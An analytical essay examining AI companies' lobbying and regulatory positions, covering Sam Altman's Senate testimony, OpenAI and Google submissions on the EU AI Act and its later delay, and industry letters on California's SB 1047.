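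Foreign competition had grown. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable open-weight model, and its app briefly overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded. Altman told the committee that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". But when Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was, he replied, "Not a huge deal." In 2023, when he still wanted an agency, he had already named China as a reason for caution about one.

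Commercial growth fits the evidence better. Altman recalled that ChatGPT had been a curiosity at his first appearance. By his second, more than 500 million people used it each week, and OpenAI was building data centres under Stargate, a $500 billion project. Altman, who in 2023 had proudly cited six months of testing before GPT-4's release, in 2025 described a delay of some months in Europe as a serious harm to users. This does not prove that money changed his mind, but with so many customers and so much construction to pay for, OpenAI would have lost far more from each month of delay under the same licence.

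Altman explained the change by saying he had learned how easily policy goes too far. This is plausible, since a chief executive who has dealt with regulators in many countries knows more about delay than one who has not. But no American agency had ever licensed a frontier model, so he could not have observed the effects of doing so, and his European example was about delays whose cause he did not state. He also did not weigh the drawbacks of licensing against his original reason for wanting it, which was the power of future systems, and he did not suggest in 2025 that they would be weaker than he had thought. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had presented OpenAI as founded on the promise of safe and beneficial AI, and Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, still gave its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He told Senator John Fetterman that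 the coming tools would do things "we can't quite wrap our heads around", and that people should approach them with humility and some caution.

If the danger was as great as before, someone who had learned that licensing was too costly would be expected to propose another way to address it. Altman proposed light federal rules and standards that industry would write first. No senator reminded him of the agency he had proposed or asked what should replace it, so he never had to explain the change. Most likely, growth gave OpenAI a strong reason to drop the proposal, and the new politics removed any penalty for doing so. Altman may well have also become sincerely more worried about bad regulation, since people often come to believe what suits them.

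In 2026, Altman moved partway back toward his 2023 position. The government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model that year under a voluntary process, and he told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that "of course" the company had taken part. As in 2023, he thought close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable.

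## Lobbying documents on the EU AI Act

Much of what OpenAI and Google asked of the European Union while legislators were drafting the AI Act became public only because journalists and campaigners sought the documents under freedom-of-information rules. Most of the companies' requests in these documents concerned whether legal duties should fall on whoever builds a general-purpose model or only on whoever puts it to a risky use.

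### Builder or user

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and attached strict duties to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

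This scheme had the weakness that Senator Hirono later found in IBM's proposal, because a large language model has no fixed use. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on a model it rents from OpenAI. If the duties fall only on the recruitment firm, it must vouch for a model whose training data it has never seen and cannot change. If they fall on OpenAI, the company must assess its model for uses it may never hear about, including many that are harmless. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reports Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, as saying that even the people who create such models do not know everything the models can do.

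The Commission at first left general-purpose systems out of the Act, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes obtained by Schyns (2023) in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. In 2022 France chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and proposed some duties for providers of these systems. The duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems, and providers would have checked their own compliance, but the large American companies objected at once.

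### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, which TIME obtained, they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a Commission source as saying that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Three months after that meeting, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with four requests. The table's right-hand column shows what Perrigo reported about later drafts.

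| Draft or proposed amendment in 2022 | What OpenAI asked for | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose systems escape the duties if they forbid high-risk uses, unless they have reason to expect misuse | Keep the exemption for providers that also assess misuse regularly and take reasonable steps against it | Parliament did not class these systems as inherently high-risk, and wrote a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
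| Systems whose text could pass as human are high-risk | Drop this, and rely on the duty to label AI output | Parliament left it out |
| A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment | Exempt changes made for safety | Not reported |
| Recruitment and student assessment are high-risk | Cover only systems with a material effect on a person's prospects | Legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist a decision |

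The June 2023 version of the Act was Parliament's position for its negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo called it the final text. The law adopted in 2024 differed from that version.

OpenAI had a good argument for its first request. Under the draft, a provider lost its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, so a company that never looked for misuse was more likely to keep the exemption than one that did. OpenAI wanted to reward companies that looked. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He had a point about enforcement, because OpenAI did not say who would check a provider's assessments or decide which steps were reasonable. But a provider that made no assessments would have lost the exemption, so OpenAI was not asking only for trust. OpenAI also accepted that a system should count as high-risk if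 it makes hiring decisions or if employers use it as a main input to those decisions. Its examples of uses to leave out were mild, such as helping a person write a job advertisement or draft exam questions.

OpenAI's third request was to be able to make safety fixes quickly. It releases a model with tight restrictions and adjusts it as it learns how people use it, and it feared that each fix might have to wait for a new assessment. It offered to withdraw a change and have it assessed if the change later turned out to threaten health, safety or rights. In a footnote, it conceded that as a provider of general-purpose systems it might not need these assessments.

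OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act as it then stood. It said the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and a spokesperson added that the company had supported the new category of foundation models.

### The charge of hypocrisy

TIME's main finding was that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger rules, but the dates do not support this well. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so the paper cannot show that the company took opposite positions at the same time. The subjects also differed, since the paper was about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2, and Altman told senators that licensing was not meant for the models of 2023, let alone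 older ones.

Altman's own remarks are better evidence for the charge. Later in May 2023, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. Parliament's draft was milder in one respect than the licence he had just proposed in Washington, because it did not require government approval before release. But unlike the licence, the EU's rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling.

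Together, the paper and the remarks are consistent with a company that opposed heavy duties on its present models but supported them for future ones. These positions do not conflict, and holding them placed little burden on the company at the time.

### Google, Microsoft and their allies

Google had made a broader objection in a July 2022 paper to the Commission, describing general-purpose systems as "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. It said the Act's rules on data, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. Google also told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of general-purpose AI. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI because providers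 could not predict everything that customers would build. OpenAI, by contrast, had proposed conditions that a provider would have to meet.

BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create, organised a similar letter and warned that the rules would hurt small developers. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign, reasoning that if the Act exempted the builders of models, the cost of compliance would fall on the small firms that used the models. Allied for Startups signed. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it told Schyns that it formed its positions in consultation with its start-up members.

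In an open letter of April 2023, more than 50 institutions and experts opposed exempting the companies that build AI models from the Act. One signatory, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, objected that an exemption would spare the companies that make the most important choices about how a model works. This is the best argument for regulating builders, because customers can refuse to use a biased model but usually cannot fix it.

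### Why a match does not prove influence

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read OpenAI's paper for TIME, concluded, "They got what they asked for." Parliament's text did match several of the requests, but that does not show that OpenAI's lobbying changed the text.

A match between one company's request and the final law is weak evidence of that company's influence, because many others wanted the same thing. Google and Microsoft had made similar requests, and in an informal paper sent to the Czech government in September 2022, the US government called risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Many centre-right members of the European Parliament shared this view. The Commission had also started from it in 2021, before any of these papers, so legislators who declined to class the models as high-risk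 were partly keeping to the original design. A match would be stronger evidence if only one company had asked for the change, or if its own wording had appeared in the law.

Counting only successful requests also exaggerates a lobbyist's power. Microsoft asked in its letter for no section on general-purpose AI, but the final Act has a chapter on it. Schyns predicted in February 2023 that legislators would postpone the matter, and called this a win for the large companies. But four months later, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid, Parliament adopted duties for foundation models.

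Records of meetings show who had access. By mid-January 2023 members of the European Parliament had reported 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI, 56 per cent of them with companies and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28, and the consumer group BEUC came second with 18. These figures are incomplete because most members need not report their meetings, and national diplomats in the Council need not report theirs at all. Schyns acknowledged that this secrecy makes it hard to trace how lobbying worked there, yet still concluded that it appeared to have had the desired effect. (A later section takes up research that measures influence by coding news reports.)

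### What 505 organisations told the Commission

The released papers come from a few very large companies. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) studied a much wider group in *AI regulation in the European Union*, using replies to a public consultation that the Commission held between February and June 2020. They excluded replies from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents, which left 505 of the 1,216 replies. About 40 per cent of those came from companies and business associations.

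The questionnaire used a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers measured each organisation's concern about AI by averaging its answers to six questions about possible harms, such as discrimination and risks to safety. They measured how strict a law it wanted by averaging its answers to six other questions about mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping, human oversight and clear liability rules. The table gives the averages their statistical model predicts for each group.

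| | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Businesses also wanted less regulation in countries with stronger AI industries. Their predicted strictness score was about 4.1 in the country with the most developed AI industry and 4.4 in the country with the least developed.

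The results make it plausible that companies sincerely support regulation in general while disputing its details. They cannot settle the dispute about models, which began two years later, because respondents were not asked who should have the duties. A company could give clear liability rules the top score while expecting its customers to be liable. The results also cover only organisations that chose to answer, and Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about applying them to others.

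### France, Germany and Italy change course

By the autumn of 2023, Parliament and Spain, the Council's new chair, were working on a tiered system. Developers of "high-impact" foundation models would have to test them for dangerous behaviour before release and submit to outside audits afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023). On 9 November several governments objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of Parliament's members, said that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at most (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

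France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes their premise that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Google had written something similar the year before. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets about their models, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reports that a parliamentary official called this "a declaration of war". The proposal reversed France's position from 2022, when it proposed duties for the providers of general-purpose systems.

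OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman the day before. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the dismissal showed that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023)).

Many observers credited the change to two start-ups that built their own models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Meyer (2023) noted in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the German government championed Aleph Alpha, and that Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022. O had said "we need more regulation" when he was a minister. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023,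 and it argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications but not models, which became the government's position. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company and dined with President Macron, wrote that for the first time in his life he could say something one week and see the state announce it the next.

This is stronger evidence of influence than a match between texts, because it includes private access, a change of position soon afterwards and a participant's own account. But both governments wanted national companies that could compete with American ones, and might have resisted the rules without being lobbied. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports suspicions that Mistral had been lobbying on behalf of Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in the company in February 2024. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into this, but the timing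 of the deal is weak evidence that Mistral was acting for Microsoft.

Start-ups had no single interest in the dispute, although lobbyists on both sides claimed to speak for them. Small firms that used AI models benefited if duties fell on the companies that built them, as the SME Alliance had recognised, but those building their own models benefited if duties fell on users.

### What the final law requires of developers

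Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours. It places duties on both builders and users of AI systems. Anyone who supplies a system for a high-risk use must meet the duties attached to that use, and developers of general-purpose models have a separate list of duties.

Every such developer must document how it trained and tested its model and give the documents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, on request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). It must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models need not supply the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 53*). The Act presumes such a risk, and applies the heavier testing, security and reporting duties, when training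 takes more than 10^25 operations, though a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Act neither requires developers to get a licence nor limits how fast they may improve their models.

Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for the large companies, because Parliament lost most of the binding duties it had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. It quoted Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who found the Act "perfectly manageable for us". But France, Germany and Italy failed to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the Act. Mensch had reason to be relieved, since by the group's own account GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold.

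### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so it provides for a code of practice that developers may follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Campaigners alleged in April 2025 that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code, and the US government sent a letter opposing it (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

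OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the list in the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it "supports AI safety" (The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

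Signing the code of practice is weaker evidence of support for regulation than it looks, because the Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. For most companies, signing was probably the easier way to obey a law that already applied to them. Bertuzzi also reported that the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, an accusation that is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal.

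### The campaign to delay the Act

Several signatories also asked the EU to loosen or postpone the same law. In OpenAI's 2025 "EU Economic Blueprint", its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged European policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules*). In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year halt to the Act's timetable for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, and the duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned.

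In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Companies had lobbied hard, and five American ones spent more than €35 million that year on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. But the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists this as a reason for the delay, along with unclear governance and higher costs than expected. The Commission might therefore have proposed a delay even without the lobbying.

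Talks between Parliament and the governments broke down in the spring of 2026. Parliament's centre-right, with German support, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectors' laws instead of the AI Act, and Siemens demanded an end to "double regulation". Benifei objected that moving them would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" (IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than the original date, and AI built into products has until 2 August 2028 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). The EU published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), nine days before the high-risk rules had been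 due to apply.

The companies that wanted a delay thus got most of one for high-risk uses, where most duties were still more than a year away in 2026. The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable, and the duties on developers were in force by that year. The Commission's powers to demand information about a model, or to order its recall, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This outcome differed from what Google and Microsoft had sought in 2022, when they argued that the law should bind those who put AI to risky uses and spare those who build general-purpose models.

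## Letters and registered positions on three state bills

Three state bills drew detailed replies from the AI industry: California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024; California's SB 53, which he signed a year later; and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025. Most of the letters, including the angriest, were about SB 1047.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Wiener amended it several times, most heavily in mid-August, so some letters criticized wording that he had already removed or would soon remove.

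### What SB 1047 required

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let developers certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was one that would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as the use of a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. A developer that could not certify this had to follow a long list of safety duties and be able to shut the model down.

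The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the certificate. It required every developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, test the model before release and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which it defined with a similar list of disasters. It barred developers from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

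| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance, at any cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or follow the safety duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
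| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General, an existing state agency with a new nine-member board, and yearly outside audits from 2026 |
| False statements | Perjury, a crime | Civil enforcement only |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% for later violations, with or without harm | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat |
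| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Possible before any harm |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the first penalty could reach $20 million, and a court could also award damages.

Neither version required a licence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted this in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and called the duties the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. It also estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model.

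### Which objections the text supported

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued on 2 August that the bill would catch start-ups. It wrote that early-stage companies routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, and a company that raises $100 million rarely spends it all on that. The firm also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill placed the duties on a "developer", defined as someone who trained a model above the threshold or fine-tuned one above a second threshold.

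The firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost and could have caught smaller companies as computing became cheaper. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum. But the firm's evidence that the threshold was already too low was wrong. It counted three models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI, but those figures covered each model's entire training, while the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

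The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, this claim came from the perjury clause, which punished lying to the state about a model's design or testing. Perjury in California requires a wilful falsehood, as Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The firm had a stronger objection. It feared that officers swearing to uncertain predictions would protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, making the statements useless. The August amendments removed perjury from the bill. By then Wiener had published a reply to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by both organisations, and he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated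 "how toxic the division is".

The venture capital association, NVCA (2024), mainly objected on 6 August to a requirement that was no longer in the bill. It wrote that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but the June version had already replaced that wording with a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The association was right that the penalties at the time included criminal liability.

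Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected in a five-page letter to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. A coalition letter from the trade association SIIA (2024) similarly asked California to wait until NIST, the federal measurement agency, had finished its work. These objections were valid for the early bill, which required developers without a safety certificate to implement all applicable guidance, including guidance not yet written. The final text required them only to consider it, which gave companies more freedom but less certainty about what a court would accept as reasonable care.

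In a coalition letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) correctly argued that the threshold was flawed because computing gets cheaper, so a rival could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. The final bill used computing prices at the start of training, so it would cover a run costing $110 million but not the same run a year later at $90 million. From 2027 the state could change the threshold for the number of operations, but only legislators could lower the $100 million floor. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups objected that nobody could determine an "average market price" for cloud computing because large customers negotiate private discounts. This objection was weaker because the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable estimate.

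The objections about the economy could not be settled by reading the bill. Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Wiener replied that people had also predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that none had happened. Andreessen Horowitz listed companies that had moved their headquarters or opened large sites elsewhere, such as Tesla and Apple, but did not show that technology regulation was the cause. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, but no court ruled on this because the bill was vetoed.

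### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter on 21 August, after the main amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board, but he did not say which safety duty was too strict.

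Sam Altman had asked Congress, not California, for a licensing agency in 2023, so OpenAI could oppose a state bill without contradicting him. But SB 1047 was milder than the licensing he had proposed, and it would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it. In his letter, Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. They would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computers and funded AI education. None would have required developers to test their models or withhold dangerous ones, so it is unclear from the letter whether OpenAI would have accepted SB 1047's duties from Congress.

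In a letter to Newsom the same day, Anthropic (2024) agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory. But it thought models might become capable of serious misuse within one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would act before they did. Congress had passed no such law by the end of 2025.

### Who answers for a modified copy

The dispute over open-weight models was harder to settle. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and start-ups that could not afford to train their own built on them. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. The downloader can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. In a letter reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, start-ups complained that the bill would hold developers partly responsible for what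 others made from their models.

The bill's text supported this complaint. The version introduced in February required developers to judge a model by what it could do after outside experts had modified it. It also required a developer without a safety certificate to prevent people from using derivatives of its model to cause critical harm. Any copy counted as a derivative, modified or not, no matter how much work someone else had put into it.

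By June the bill limited the original developer's responsibility for modified models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new model and responsible for it. Below that level the original developer remained responsible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this was nearly a third of the computation needed to train a covered model, and doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked and uncertain figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A modification far below the threshold could therefore make a safe model unsafe.

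The August amendments narrowed the developer's responsibility but did not remove it. Suppose Meta trains a covered model for $200 million and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards, then uses it in an attack on a power grid that causes $600 million of damage. The stranger has committed a crime, but has used too little computation to count as a developer, so the bill's duties still fall on Meta.

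Meta would be liable only if its model caused or "materially enabled" the harm and Meta had failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing what the model could do without its safeguards. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not count. The final text required the safety protocol to explain how testing dealt with later modifications.

Read literally, the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the stranger's copy and nearly every other one. This was probably a drafting mistake. Even on that reading, Meta might still be liable, because a court could find that its original model had materially enabled the attack.

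It also remained unclear how much care was reasonable for a model that its developer could not recall. A court would have considered whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with "comparably powerful models", which might include OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model. A judge could have held Meta to the same standard or applied a different one to open-weight models.

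Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish any covered model that it had tested and reasonably judged free of highly hazardous capabilities. That is correct, but the bill favoured closed models when tests did find such capabilities. If a model could help to build a biological weapon, a closed developer could add safeguards and sell access to it. An open-weight developer might have to keep the weights private, because users could remove the safeguards. People who think dangerous models should stay private would call this the purpose of the bill. Its opponents thought the loss to research and competition would be greater than the danger.

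Opponents also feared that the "kill switch" provision would require developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. The committee had explained in June that the duty covered only models under the developer's own control, although its analysis summarized the definition loosely. The final text stated the limit explicitly.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill created new liability, because existing law often bars negligence claims for purely financial loss when a contract governs the software. This argument is weak when applied to the disasters SB 1047 covered, because most victims of a weapon or a grid attack would have no contract with the developer, and many would have suffered injury or property damage. But the firm was right that the bill added duties, audits and penalties that ordinary negligence law lacked.

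Some critics had no model business as large as Meta's to protect. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible development but thought SB 1047 needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and DeepSeek released its widely used open-weight model four months later, so Chinese developers did not need the bill to pass in order to catch up.

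### What Anthropic asked for

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes instead of dictating in advance how to prevent them. Companies would have to publish safety protocols and be honest about them, but could decide what the protocols contained. If a company's weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

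Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities. It also argued that an AI company should answer for a criminal's misuse even though a laptop manufacturer does not, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help, while a manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack. That argument works best for closed models, since users can undo the training of an open-weight one.

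Anthropic's plan depended on companies fearing lawsuits, which might come too late to help anyone. A company may also take too little care to prevent a disaster that it thinks is very unlikely, or that would bankrupt it long before it had paid for the damage.

The final bill adopted some of its requests:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
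| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophe | Partly adopted: penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Set a cost floor for fine-tuning of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million |
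| Stop requiring cloud companies to check large customers | Rejected |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected: 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other" grave harms | Rejected |

On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original, and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic said it was not certain of this, and warned that the audit rules and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach. It never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though many people took the letter for an endorsement. It did say that the burden was manageable for companies like itself, which contradicted the industry's claim that the bill was unworkable.

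Anthropic, one of the companies SB 1047 would have regulated, helped to rewrite the bill, as critics could fairly point out. But the main changes it won weakened enforcement against every large developer and did not keep competitors out of the market. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the changes.

### Supporters and opponents who broke ranks

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in late August 2024, although it would have applied to his company, xAI. He had signed the pause letter the year before, and his support for a binding rule was consistent with his earlier warnings. He was also connected to one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, whose founder, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI on safety.

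At least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting the bill on 9 September, according to an encyclopaedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. They were a small fraction of the companies' workforces, but current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's opposition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told The Markup that the bill's whistleblower rules might have prevented or exposed a breach of safety procedure that he said he had seen in 2022. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about those rules in their long letters.

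Prominent scientists also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, supported it. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Hinton as calling it "a very sensible approach". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a pioneer of computer vision, feared that it would protect large companies and harm universities and small firms. Andreessen Horowitz had funded an AI start-up she founded. Readers of her published criticism needed to know this, but it does not refute her argument.

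Several Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, which came from a state senator in their own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. On 15 August, she and seven other Californian members asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. They argued that developers could not "completely control what end users do with their products". This argument was stronger against a guarantee of safety than against a duty of reasonable care, which does not require complete control. Four days later, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

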